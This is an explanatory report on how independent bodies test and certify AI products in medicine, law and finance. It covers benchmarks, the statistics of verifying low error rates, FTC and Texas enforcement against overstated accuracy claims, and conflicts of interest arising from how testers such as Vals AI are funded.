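# Independent assurance bodies for AI in medicine, law and finance

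## What independent assurance bodies do and why buyers want them

An independent assurance body for artificial intelligence (AI) tests the claims developers make for their AI products, or certifies those who do such testing. It is separate from both the developer, the company that makes and sells the product, and the customer that buys it. Developers offer hospitals, law firms, banks and public agencies software that flags disease on a scan, answers questions about a contract or works through a company's accounts. They often sell it with a competence claim, which is a statement that the product does a professional task to a stated standard, such as that of a practising lawyer. Few buyers can check such a claim themselves.

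A law firm that wants an AI assistant for reviewing contracts can tell the products apart only by running several side by side on real work. According to the *Vals Legal AI Report*, which the testing company Vals AI published in February 2025, one trade directory listed over 80 AI legal assistants, many of them built for the same few tasks. Comparing them is slow and expensive, and Vals AI thought that generally only the largest firms could do it. Even at those firms, lawyers were beginning to suffer from "pilot-fatigue".

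Most of the expense of testing a product comes from marking its output. Someone who can tell a good answer from a plausible one has to read every output, and in a law firm that is someone whose time the firm bills to clients. Vals AI estimated that marking the work of five products and a control group of lawyers by hand would have taken one person more than 400 hours. Many tasks also have no agreed right answer to mark against, since two experienced lawyers will amend the same contract differently. Results can also go out of date quickly. A developer may replace the software tested in a spring pilot by autumn, and Vals AI called its own results a snapshot that it would have to repeat.

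The problem is harder for hospitals, because they need to know how a tool affects patients. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, the October 2025 report by Angus, Khera and colleagues of a meeting convened by the medical journal JAMA, gives the example of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The same alert may work differently in an emergency department and on a ward, or in a teaching hospital and a community one, and much depends on how staff fit it into their routine. Measuring such effects can cost more than developing the tool did, and many hospitals lack the money, the expertise or enough patients to do it. The report quotes Robert Califf, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who did not believe that any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That is probably too sweeping, since the report also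 points to health systems whose methods others could borrow, but it suggests how rare the capacity is.

Surveys suggest that buyers want independent assurance. In Factor's *Trust and Confidence Remain the Biggest Barriers to Legal AI Adoption* (2026), based on 204 responses from legal leaders, 82.7% reported broad access to AI but 22.1% reported high trust in its outputs. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the British Standards Institution (BSI) cites research in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation validated them. Factor works with legal teams on adopting AI and BSI sells validation, so both have an interest in these answers.

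### The information gap

A developer knows what data went into its product, which tests it ran and which it abandoned, where the product fails and what changed last month. The buyer gets a demonstration, a price and some testimonials. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and it hurts careful developers as well as buyers. If a hospital cannot tell an accurate product from an inaccurate one, it has no reason to pay more for accuracy, and a developer that spent money on accuracy earns little from it.

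Hospitals cannot rely on the FDA alone to establish that an AI tool helps patients. The agency has cleared more than 1,200 AI tools as medical devices, but as Angus and colleagues explain, clearance does not necessarily require evidence that patients do better, and US law puts much administrative software and some clinical decision support outside the agency's reach. *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026) describes research on roughly 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Most of the recalled devices from publicly traded companies had not gone through clinical testing, and many of the recalls came within a year of clearance.

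Developers also publish tests of their own products, some of them careful. Ivo (2026), which sells contract-review software, reported a trial in which three attorneys marked reviews of 19 real contracts without knowing who had produced them. Ivo's product scored 4.52 out of 10, a human lawyer 4.56, and Claude for Word, a general-purpose assistant, 3.50. The company calls the benchmark "independent" and "third-party", but in the same press release its chief executive says "We designed this benchmark". Blind marking guards against favouritism by the judges, but it does not affect earlier decisions, such as which contracts to use and how to set up each product. Ivo's software received the playbooks, the written instructions for the review, in its configuration, while Claude for Word received them in a user's prompt. The company says this reflects how people use the two products, and it may be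 right. But a different tester might have set them up differently, and a buyer cannot know how much of the one-point lead would then remain.

Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) is more open about who ran the test. The company reported that its legal product answered all 200 questions of a practice bar exam correctly, while three general models each missed between 13 and 23. Its chief executive said "We tested ourselves" and invited anyone to repeat the work using the published method. This is better practice than most marketing. But the questions are multiple choice with an answer key, which a client's problem does not have, and an invitation to replicate the test is of little use to a firm that had no time to run a pilot.

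A developer can use a test that somebody else designed to assess its own product. Grosser (2026), in *We Scored 100% on the Finance Benchmark. Here's What That Actually Means*, claims a perfect score for the spreadsheet product Sourcetable on a Vals AI test of financial analysis, against 67% for the model Claude Opus 4.5. Vals AI divided the 927 questions in version 2 of that test, now archived, into a public set, a private validation set and a set that it held back. Anyone can practise on the public questions, so a buyer who sees a score like Sourcetable's needs to know which questions were used and who marked the answers.

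Another weakness is selective publication. A developer that runs five comparisons and wins one can publish only that one, however carefully it ran each test.

### External validation, benchmarks and human baselines

External validation means testing a product on data that its developer neither supplied nor used in building it. For example, if a company builds a sepsis alert from a large teaching hospital's records, an outside group might run the alert on last year's records from a community hospital and count the missed cases and false alarms. In local validation, the community hospital then tries the alert on its own patients, within its staff's working routine.

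A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets a tester compare many products on equal terms. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* consists of 262 expert-written questions on US immigration law. On 28 October 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.44%. Vals AI keeps the questions it scores on private, so developers cannot tune a model to them. The score is for a general model, though, and a law firm usually buys a product that adds its own search tools and instructions to one. Such scores are also easy to read too much into. Tobey and colleagues quote the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which says that many AI evaluations do not state precisely what they measured.

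A human baseline is the score of professionals given the same tasks under stated conditions. For its 2025 legal report, Vals AI had a staffing company recruit "average" independent lawyers, who received the same instructions as the AI tools and had two weeks to answer. They did not know they were in a study. The best tool beat the lawyers on questions about documents, 94.8% to 70.1%, but lost to them on redlining (marking up changes to a contract), 65.0% to 79.7%. A developer could truthfully advertise "better than lawyers" by citing the first result and omitting the second. The baseline itself also needs checking, because it may rest on very few people. In Ivo's trial it was a single lawyer who scored 4.56 out of 10, so near-parity with a human meant scoring close to that one lawyer.

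### Testing, certification and accreditation

Companies sell at least three different services as "AI assurance", and a buyer who confuses them can pay for the wrong one.

Product testing means giving the product tasks and measuring its output. *Conformity assessment*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines testing as determining one or more of a product's characteristics, usually in a laboratory, and gives blood tests as an example.

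Certification is written assurance from an independent body that something meets set requirements. In AI, it can cover a product, but very often it covers an organisation's governance, including its committees, policies, staff training and procedures for reporting harm. Certifying governance does not involve measuring how well the organisation's AI tools perform, so a hospital with exemplary governance can still own a tool that misses tumours. Good procedures should make it more likely that someone notices the problem.

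Accreditation is a formal judgement that a tester or certifier is itself competent and impartial. JASANZ's *What’s the difference between accreditation and certification?* gives the example of a dairy farm that hires a certification body to confirm that its milk meets Australian standards. JASANZ, an accreditation body, vouches for the certification body but does not certify the milk.

A single body can offer several of these services, as BSI does. Biometric Update reports that in October 2026 BSI began testing finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots and summarisers, for correctness and consistency. It also introduced a certificate for how well a developer manages the risks of a particular product, and it was already certifying organisations' governance of AI against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The web page for the testing service, BSI's *AI Performance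 Assessment for Large Language Models*, lists accreditation by three national accreditation bodies as a reason to choose BSI. That accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so it is not an outside verdict on how well BSI tests chatbots.

The terms are also easy to confuse in American health care, where some schemes use "accreditation" for reviewing an organisation's governance, which is certification in ISO's terms. URAC, a long-established accreditor of health organisations, offers AI accreditation to developers and hospitals. Its chief executive told Fierce Healthcare that it examines the quality of the programme, "not the commas or the coding in the tool".

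Testing has grown faster than accreditation of the testers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at 524 and called the quality of their services unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but none were issued by an accredited organisation.

### The bodies by field

In health, most of the active schemes examine organisations:

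- The Joint Commission, which accredits most US health systems, certifies how a health system governs and monitors its AI; it does not certify individual products, as Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* notes.
- URAC reviews the AI programmes of developers and users, including their contracts, data and transparency, according to Fierce Healthcare.
- ECRI, a nonprofit, plans to work with the FDA on tracking how AI devices perform once hospitals are using them, as reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).
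- The Coalition for Health AI once promoted a national network of laboratories to test the models themselves, a plan that Fierce Healthcare describes as no longer in the works.

In law, private companies test outputs:

- Vals AI scores legal products and general models on tasks that law firms supply.
- Percipient has experienced attorneys grade general models on memos, contracts and document review, as it sets out in Percipient's *New Study* (2026).

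Finance has fewer bodies of its own:

- Vals AI has tested models on the work of entry-level financial analysts.
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which shares the initials BSI with the British body, has published almost 100 criteria for examining financial AI systems, according to d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance*.

UKAS, the British national accreditation service, works across all fields and examines the certifiers.

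### What makes a check real

Three questions apply to every body on this list: who pays it, what access it needs, and what would show that the companies it tests have captured it. A tester is captured when it has come to serve those it tests, or its funders, over the people who rely on its reports. Vals AI discloses that at least one company in its legal study was a customer, and Percipient helps AI developers improve the kind of model it grades, but payment alone does not prove capture. Better evidence would be that a tester's paying customers never do badly, or that it softens its method after a customer complains. A tester's access limits what it can find. The UK government describes a range from full access to a system's inner workings down to reading its documentation, and reports that testers often struggle to get the information they need.

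A tester could do well on all of this and still have no effect on developers. Testing affects them only if a product can fail, outsiders learn of the failure, and the developer loses something as a result.

The Consumer Technology Association's standard for predictive health AI does not meet the first condition. Developers declare their own compliance and the association does not review them, Fierce Healthcare reports, so there is no examination that a developer could fail. The 2025 legal study met the second condition only in part, because Vals AI let companies withdraw before publication. LexisNexis withdrew its product from three tasks after the report had been written, and readers learned of the withdrawal but not the scores.

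Evaluators have published findings that some health apps sold directly to the public gave harmful advice or inadequate support in a mental health crisis. The market, already worth more than $70 billion a year, does not appear to have slowed, Angus and colleagues observe. Hospitals and law firms are better placed to hold developers to account, since they can refuse to sign a contract without a test report. Few will do so while reports are scarce, and developers have little reason to commission reports that no buyer demands. URAC's chief executive described the same problem with accreditation to Fierce Healthcare: organisations are unlikely to seek it until regulators require it, and regulators are unlikely to require it while few organisations have it.

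## Turning a developer's claim into something that can be tested

No test can disprove a developer's claim that a product is "highly accurate" unless the developer defines how accurate that is. Before anyone can test a competence claim, someone has to rewrite it so that a specific result would prove it wrong.

To test a developer's claim that its tool reviews contracts as well as a lawyer, the tester first has to define the task (for example, finding clauses that breach the client's written policy, but not negotiating them), the population of cases (such as supply contracts under English law) and the product version, including its settings. The tester also has to specify which lawyers the tool is compared with, how experienced they are and how much time they have. Finally, the tester has to choose a measure, such as the share of risky clauses that the tool finds, and the threshold it has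 to reach.

The seventh part is the cost of each kind of error, which a buyer needs to know because it can change which tool is better. Suppose a batch of contracts contains 100 risky clauses. Tool A misses 2 of them and wrongly flags 30 harmless clauses, while tool B misses 6 and wrongly flags 5. If a missed clause costs the client $10,000 on average and a false flag wastes $50 of a lawyer's time, A's errors cost $21,500 and B's cost $60,250. On small contracts, where a missed clause costs only $200, A's errors cost $1,900 and B's cost $1,450, so B is the better tool.

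### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals software that drafts summaries of patients' condition and treatment. Like other generative AI, it can hallucinate, or confidently state something false. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving it patient data in real time. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement over that figure and others (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). The state's investigation found that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived the hospitals, but the announcement gives no corrected rate.

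The company's earlier publicity was ambiguous about its error rate. In a press release about its first million summaries, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a "hallucination rate of <.001", with no unit, and further down a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 0.1%. The two figures match if .001 is a proportion, but the first seems to cover all hallucinations and the second only severe ones. A rate of 0.1% is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the rate in the Texas case. The company did not explain in the release how it measured the rate. It also credited the low rate partly to human supervision, so a reader cannot tell how the software would do alone.

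The table shows one way to turn the advertised rate into a testable claim. The choices in the last column are examples and do not come from Pieces or the state.

| Part | What a hospital cannot tell from the advertised rate | A version that a tester could use |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the rate describes the software alone or the software plus human reviewers | Drafting a daily summary from the patient's record, before anyone corrects it |
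| Population of cases | Which patients and wards | Adults on the general wards of four named hospitals in one month |
| Product version | Which release, and which hospital's custom settings | The release in use on a stated date, with each hospital's own settings |
| Comparator | Whether doctors make fewer such errors or more | Summaries that doctors at the same hospitals wrote for similar patients |
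| Measure | What counts as "severe", and who decides | Share of summaries with a false statement that two physicians separately judge could cause serious harm |
| Threshold | How sure the developer is of the rate | Below 1 in 1,000 summaries, with 95% confidence |
| Cost of each kind of error | Whether the software leaves out important facts | A separate limit on dangerous omissions |

The 2023 release offered a comparison with studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10% of patients' medical records. The comparison is weak because a record can build up over years and have many authors, which leaves far more room for an error than there is in one summary.

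The last row matters because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy may contain no hallucination. epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), a synopsis of a JAMA Network Open study, identifies missing details as the main remaining concern about AI-drafted summaries. A developer could lower its hallucination rate by making its software include fewer details, but this might not make patients safer.

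Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to report its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on them. The agreement runs for five years, though the state can end it after one if the company asks. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). The company told HIPAA Journal, a publication on health privacy, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believed it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and the two sides never resolved whether the rate was true.

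### How many error-free outputs a claim needs

Checking a rate that low would have taken an enormous amount of work. Suppose physicians examine *n* summaries and find no severe error. The true rate could still be above zero, since they may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p* and the summaries are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

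In the JAMA Network Open study, according to epocrates, reviewers judged none of the 100 AI-drafted summaries with detailed safety feedback likely to cause severe harm. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of severe harm is 3%. The result is encouraging for a pilot, but it cannot rule out severe harm from 1 summary in 34, about 3,000 times the rate Pieces advertised.

Supporting a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of expert time, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one physician. That is about 60 times as long as Vals AI estimated it would take to mark its legal study by hand. Five minutes may be far too short. In research by the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel, described by Clinical Trials Arena, a well-trained clinician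 took 92 minutes on average to label one AI-generated summary. Looking only for severe errors should be quicker, but the reviewer still has to read the medical record being summarized.

| Claimed rate | Error-free summaries needed | Hours at 5 minutes each | Hours at 92 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25,000 | 460,000 |
| Below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 250,000 | 4.6 million |

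The bottom row is there because the chief executive of Pieces Technologies said in 2023 that the company was on track for fewer than one severe error per million summaries.

These are minimum figures. The formula assumes independent outputs, but the company's first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. A false diagnosis in one summary may well reappear in the patient's next one, so a cautious tester would count patients instead. Finding no errors for any of the 72,000 would then support only a rate below 1 in 24,000 patients. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, the number of summaries needed rises from 300,000 to 375,000. Even if they catch every error, finding one raises it from 300,000 to about 474,000.

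Even a good product can fail such a test. If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 200,000, half the claimed rate, the software would still have about a 78% chance of making at least one in 300,000 summaries. To have a fair chance of passing, a developer needs either a product much better than its claim or a larger sample.

Heavy use of a product does not show how often it makes errors. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. That many summaries would contain about 54 severe errors at a rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 5,400 at 1 in 1,000. A hospital cannot tell from the total which rate is closer to the truth unless somebody checked the summaries. In the 2023 release, a senior doctor at a client hospital was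 somewhat reassured by how rarely clinicians edited the drafts, but clinicians only correct the errors they notice.

Software can reduce the work by flagging suspect summaries for physicians to read. Clinical Trials Arena reports that Mendel's detection tool tended to overestimate the number of hallucinations. Here that is safer than underestimating, because a physician can dismiss a false flag. But the tool could still miss hallucinations, so physicians would have to check a sample of the summaries it passed, and the rule of three applies to that sample too.

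It is sensible for most developers to advertise an error rate that they have the resources to support. Supporting a claim of fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries takes about 250 hours of checking, assuming five minutes per summary. This claim is less impressive in marketing than a lower error rate would be, but a hospital could use it.

### A sound test of a narrower claim

A developer can also run a good test and then advertise something broader than what it tested. This is probably the most common way for a claim to go beyond its evidence, and it is easy to miss because the score may be genuine.

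Workado sells a detector that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text. It advertised over 98% accuracy across all types of text. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. On non-academic text, accuracy was about 53%. Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* quotes the complaint as saying that the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. The 98% may have been a fair figure for abstracts, but according to the complaint, Workado had never tested whether the detector did as well on its customers' kind of writing.

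The decisive figure, 53%, came from what the FTC called "independent testing", not from the company. But it is also incomplete as a claim, because the press release applies it to "general-purpose content" while the published analysis applies it to AI-generated text. If the analysis is correct, the detector missed nearly half of the AI-generated texts, and the figure does not measure how often the detector would wrongly accuse a human writer, which an editor would need to know when deciding whether to drop a freelancer.

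Developers can also claim too much from exam results. A developer whose model answers 95% of medical licensing questions correctly might advertise "physician-level diagnosis". But the question writer has already selected the relevant findings and included the right answer among the options, whereas a doctor in a clinic has to work out what to ask, notice what the patient leaves out, and decide whether anything is wrong. A human candidate's pass is informative partly because the candidate has also spent years treating patients under supervision. The model has not, so the same score is weaker evidence of clinical skill.

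A buyer can catch most of these cases by filling in the seven parts twice, once for the test and once for the advertisement. The two versions would differ in the population of cases for Workado, and also in the task for the medical exam.

### What enforcement adds

DoNotPay promoted a subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer" and an adequate substitute for a human one. According to the FTC, the company had not tested whether the service performed at a human lawyer's level, and had not hired or retained attorneys to check its legal features. Gizmodo's *DoNotPay Has to Pay Up Over World's First Robot Lawyer* reports that a quotation likening the company's work to that of human lawyers came from a Los Angeles Times website where high school students publish their own writing. In January 2025 the commissioners voted 5-0 for a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and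 notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from advertising, without sufficient evidence, that the service performs like a real lawyer.

In a letter to a campaign group about the case, the FTC (2025) described the charge as one of "unsubstantiated claims". A company breaks the law if it lacks adequate evidence for a claim when it advertises, so the burden falls on the developer, and the FTC did not have to show that the chatbot was worse than a lawyer. An assurance body can report that a developer refused to hand over its evidence, but it cannot fine the developer for lacking evidence.

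The FTC has continued to bring cases since then, including more than a dozen in 2025 against companies that allegedly exaggerated or invented AI capabilities, according to Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, a lawyers' commentary. Many concerned claims made to other businesses, which are subject to the same rules on evidence. This matters to hospitals and law firms. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total. They had sold small businesses an AI service that supposedly targeted advertisements by listening to conversations through people's devices. The FTC alleged that the service actually consisted of bought-in email lists, according to Mondaq's *FTC Settlement Highlights Risks Of Deceptive AI Marketing Claims*.

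Politics has narrowed the work somewhat. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or drop any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the agency set aside its order against Rytr (DiResta, *The Federal Trade Commission's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Rytr sold a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. The FTC had objected to what the tool made possible (Holland & Knight, 2026), so dropping the order does little to protect a developer that lies about accuracy. A policy statement the FTC proposed in July 2026 concerns companies that secretly sacrifice accuracy for some other goal. It leaves out ordinary hallucinations, according to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposal Warns Businesses On Accuracy Of AI Output*. Advertising a false hallucination rate should still count as deception.

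Even at full strength, enforcement comes late. Workado's claims about its training data were on its website in October 2023, eighteen months before the FTC's complaint in April 2025. A law firm choosing software now cannot wait that long to learn whether a claim is sound.

Enforcement also reaches few claims. There are about a dozen federal cases a year across all industries, while there are dozens of AI legal assistants alone. Regulators with limited staff have good reason to pick flagrant cases, such as a service that was advertised as listening to conversations but did not. An accuracy figure that is five points too high would be harder to disprove and less likely to attract their attention, though it could easily decide a purchase.

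The penalties can also be small. Air AI, which sold business opportunities, settled charges that it had misled entrepreneurs about, among other things, likely earnings and how well its services performed. CFO Dive reports that the judgment was for $18 million, but Air AI's operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest.

The Workado order comes closest to what a buyer would want from every developer. While it is in force, normally for 20 years, the company must have evidence "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness" to support any claim about how well its detectors work. It must also post a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order doesn't bind competitors with equally weak figures, but a buyer could ask for the same evidence in its contract with them.

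## Deciding who pays for the test

Even the modest claim that a product makes fewer than 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries takes 250 hours of expert checking to support, which costs $50,000 at $200 an hour. A single hospital would struggle to justify that for one product. A hundred hospitals could pay $500 each, but any one of them would do better to let the others pay and then read the results. The developer is the obvious payer because it can pay once and show the report to every customer, but testers who are paid by developers have a reason to keep them happy.

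Other sources of money avoid this problem but have their own.

| Source of money | What it makes possible | Bias it invites | How the bias would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees from the tested developer | Access to the product, and a report that every buyer can read | Leniency, since the developer can take its next order elsewhere | Paying developers rarely do badly, or results bunch just above the pass mark |
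| Fees or subscriptions from buyers | Tests of products whose developers would never pay for one | Attention to the largest subscribers, and reluctance to embarrass those that have already bought | Tasks resemble big subscribers' work, and smaller buyers cannot see the results |
| Membership dues | Steady income and shared standards | Standards that no important member would fail | Draft requirements soften after members comment |
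| Philanthropy | Tests that nobody would commission, including tests of products likely to fail | The donor's own interests | Topics follow the donor's campaigns, and work stops when the grant does |
| Public funds | Results that anyone can use free of charge | Caution about companies that the government wants to promote | Critical reports come out late or not at all |
| Venture capital | Hiring and test-building before there is much income | Pressure to win large customers, and favour towards the investors' other companies | Those companies escape testing, or do better than they do with other testers |

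Buyers sometimes contribute work instead of money. For its first legal report, Vals AI obtained over 500 sample tasks, with reference answers, from eight law firms, four of which stayed anonymous. If each sample took a lawyer one hour at $500, the firms gave about $250,000 worth of time. Their help kept the test close to real practice, but most of the samples came from firms among the 100 largest in the US, so a two-partner family law practice would learn less from the scores. Some of the contributors may also have been using the products under test. Harvey (2025), which sells one of those products, reports that more than half of those 100 firms were its customers by December 2025.

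Dues can bring both sides of a market into one organisation, as the Coalition for Health AI has done with developers and health systems. But members who pay for a standard usually expect a say in it. Public money can produce criteria that everyone may use, such as those from the German Federal Office for Information Security for financial AI, but a bank still has to find and pay someone to examine a product against them.

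Philanthropic funding is most useful when a review is likely to produce bad news. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, an American nonprofit funded by philanthropy, published negative findings on apps and connected devices that help people manage diabetes. A developer would have had little reason to commission that review and even less reason to publish it. A foundation does not depend on the goodwill of the companies it reviews, but it can still choose the wrong studies or the wrong measure of benefit. The companies are often best placed to notice such mistakes, so buyers should read their replies along with the findings.

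### Vals AI's money

Vals AI depends on developers, buyers and venture capital. Krishnan (2026), in *Series A*, announced in August that the company he co-founded had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, so the investors in the round bought roughly a tenth of it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round, joined by two existing investors, 8VC and Bloomberg Beta, and two new ones, HRT Ventures and NextLadder Ventures. *Vals AI*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, also lists an earlier round of $5 million in April 2024.

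Krishnan also wrote that revenue had "grown 8x compared with all of 2025", that the customer base had doubled and that the staff had tripled in six months. He gave no revenue figures, so revenue could have grown from $500,000 to $4 million or from $5 million to $40 million. He did not say whether the newer figure was money already earned or a monthly rate multiplied up to a year. If the revenue and customer figures cover the same period, the average customer now spends about four times as much as before, so losing one would hurt the company more.

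These customers pay for private tests, not for the public league tables. Sacra describes AI laboratories, large financial institutions and hospital systems buying these tests under negotiated contracts, with no published prices. The public benchmarks attract them by earning press coverage and trust. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* (2026) says "both sides of the market" use the same infrastructure, laboratories to see where their models stand and businesses to decide what to deploy.

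This arrangement gives Vals AI a strong reason to be honest, because a bank would stop paying for its advice if it found that the public scores were for sale. It protects less well against small favours, which nobody at the bank would notice. A tester can help a large customer by choosing tasks that suit the customer's product, or by taking its complaints about a question more seriously than a stranger's.

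Outsiders could look for such favours if they knew who the customers were. In its February 2025 legal report, Vals AI disclosed "a customer relationship with one or more of the participants", which could mean any or all of the four: Thomson Reuters, vLex, Harvey and Vecflow. Harvey entered six tasks and had the top score among the AI tools on five. Readers can't treat this as evidence for or against favouritism without knowing whether Harvey was a customer.

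Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, from October 2025, makes the same disclosure about Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and OpenAI, but its method offered more protection against bias. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them, which would have made it hard to favour a customer. At least two people scored each answer, and the developers did not see the questions in advance.

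As in Ivo's trial, though, blind marking could not affect choices made earlier, in this case how much weight to give each criterion. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and style and format 10%. The three specialist legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher for their sources. After weighting, those six points added 2.4 points to their overall lead, and only four points separated the best AI product in the study from the worst. Lawyers do care about sources, and nothing suggests that Vals AI chose the weights to please anyone. Still, a different and equally defensible weighting would have made the specialist products look less worth paying for, so it matters whether their developers were Vals AI's customers.

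Alexi (2025) announced its result under the headline "Independent Benchmark Validates Alexi's Performance", although Counsel Stack had the highest score on every criterion. A law firm that sees the word "independent" in an advertisement will reasonably assume that the developer does not pay the tester, but Vals AI's disclosure leaves unclear whether Alexi pays it.

Vals AI also sells licences that could affect scores more directly. According to its methodology page, companies can license the private validation set for most of its own benchmarks for internal use. Vals AI provides statistical evidence that results on that set correlate with results on the test set, which produces the published scores. That correlation makes the validation set worth buying, because a developer can find out how it would probably score and fix its weak points first. The product's buyers gain too if the fixes make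 it better at the work in general. But if the fixes only help with questions written in Vals AI's style, a developer with a licence will outscore an equally good one without. Publishing which of the ranked companies hold licences would let readers allow for this.

### Investors on both sides

Andreessen Horowitz also led a $160 million round in Harvey in December 2025, eight months before it backed Vals AI. The round valued Harvey at $8 billion and was four times the size of Vals AI's. Neither company has said how much of its round came from the lead investor, but Andreessen Horowitz may well have more money in Harvey, which took the test, than in Vals AI, which marked it.

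Vals AI published both of its legal reports before either investment was announced, and the second report did not cover Harvey. So there is no reason to think this investment influenced Harvey's published scores. The conflict of interest concerns the next legal report, in which Harvey might do badly.

Sequoia Capital may be an older financial link between Vals AI and Harvey. Sacra lists it among the investors in Vals AI's 2024 round. Sequoia is also a major backer of Harvey, and co-led the $200 million round in March 2026 that valued Harvey at $11 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Legal AI Startup Harvey Raises Funds at $11 Billion Valuation* (2026). If Sacra is right, Sequoia already owned part of Vals AI when the first legal report came out. Vals AI's announcement does not mention Sequoia, so this rests on one secondary source.

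An investor with about a tenth of the shares cannot order a better score, and it would be foolish to try, since Vals AI is worth little if people stop believing its results. Commercial incentives are a more likely source of influence. Sacra expects legal AI companies such as Harvey to be among Vals AI's next customers, because they want outside validation to show to buyers. Vals AI could then be testing a company that is also its customer and in which its own lead investor holds a stake. Its staff would see, without being told, that an unflattering report would be awkward.

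Vals AI's methodology page explains how it calculates error bars but has no policy on conflicts of interest or funding. A useful policy would be short and would require the company to name the customers in each ranking and the companies that share its investors, disclose whether investors see results before publication, and send tests of companies such as Harvey to outside markers. Outside marking should be practical, since the company already used it for its legal research study.

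The investors say little about the problem in their announcements. *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026) makes Andreessen Horowitz's case that every market needs an "independent scorekeeper" and compares Vals AI with the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P, company auditors, and the product-safety certifier UL. It does not mention Harvey, although the page links to a general list of the firm's investments. The comparison is also less reassuring than it seems meant to be, because rating agencies earn most of their rating fees from the borrowers they rate, companies pay their own auditors, and manufacturers pay UL. 8VC correctly describes Vals AI as "a party with no model to sell", but Vals AI's customers and its lead investor's other companies sell products.

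Andreessen Horowitz also invested in a second evaluator, LMArena, a site where the public votes on models' answers, as Midha announced in *Investing in LMArena* (2025). The two firms use quite different methods, but a buyer who checks one's ranking against the other's is still comparing firms that share an investor.

Investors can also shape a tester's choice of subjects. In November 2026, three months after joining the round, NextLadder Ventures published a benchmark analysis of financial advice jointly with Vals AI. NextLadder Ventures' *Leading AI Models Still Missing Critical Details When Giving Financial Advice* (2026) has a headline that is unwelcome news for the laboratories, some of which are Vals AI's customers. This is modest evidence that their fees have not kept the company from publishing criticism. The evidence is only modest because criticizing leading models in general is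 less risky for a tester than telling one large customer that its product came last.

### Testers that also sell training data

A company can earn far more from improving models than from ranking them. Sacra describes Scale AI as combining its own benchmark datasets with a large workforce of human experts, and selling businesses a single service that covers data creation, labelling, benchmarking and monitoring. This has advantages, because a firm that already employs hundreds of specialists can write a hard test quickly, and its income from data can pay for benchmarks that would never cover their own costs.

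The same firm can then supply both the test and the training data for passing it, which is a problem. Suppose it publishes a benchmark on which every model fails at reading loan agreements, and also sells a laboratory 10,000 worked examples of the task. The laboratory's next model scores higher. The experts who wrote the examples may well have written the test too, or trained the people who did. The examples will then resemble the test in phrasing and in what counts as a good answer, which can raise the score even if no test question leaks.

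A second benchmark of the same skill, from a firm that sold the laboratory nothing, would help to show whether the purchased data had improved that skill. If the model gained 15 points on the data seller's test and 12 on the second, it probably got better at reading loan agreements. If it gained only 2 on the second, it mostly learned to satisfy the data seller's graders.

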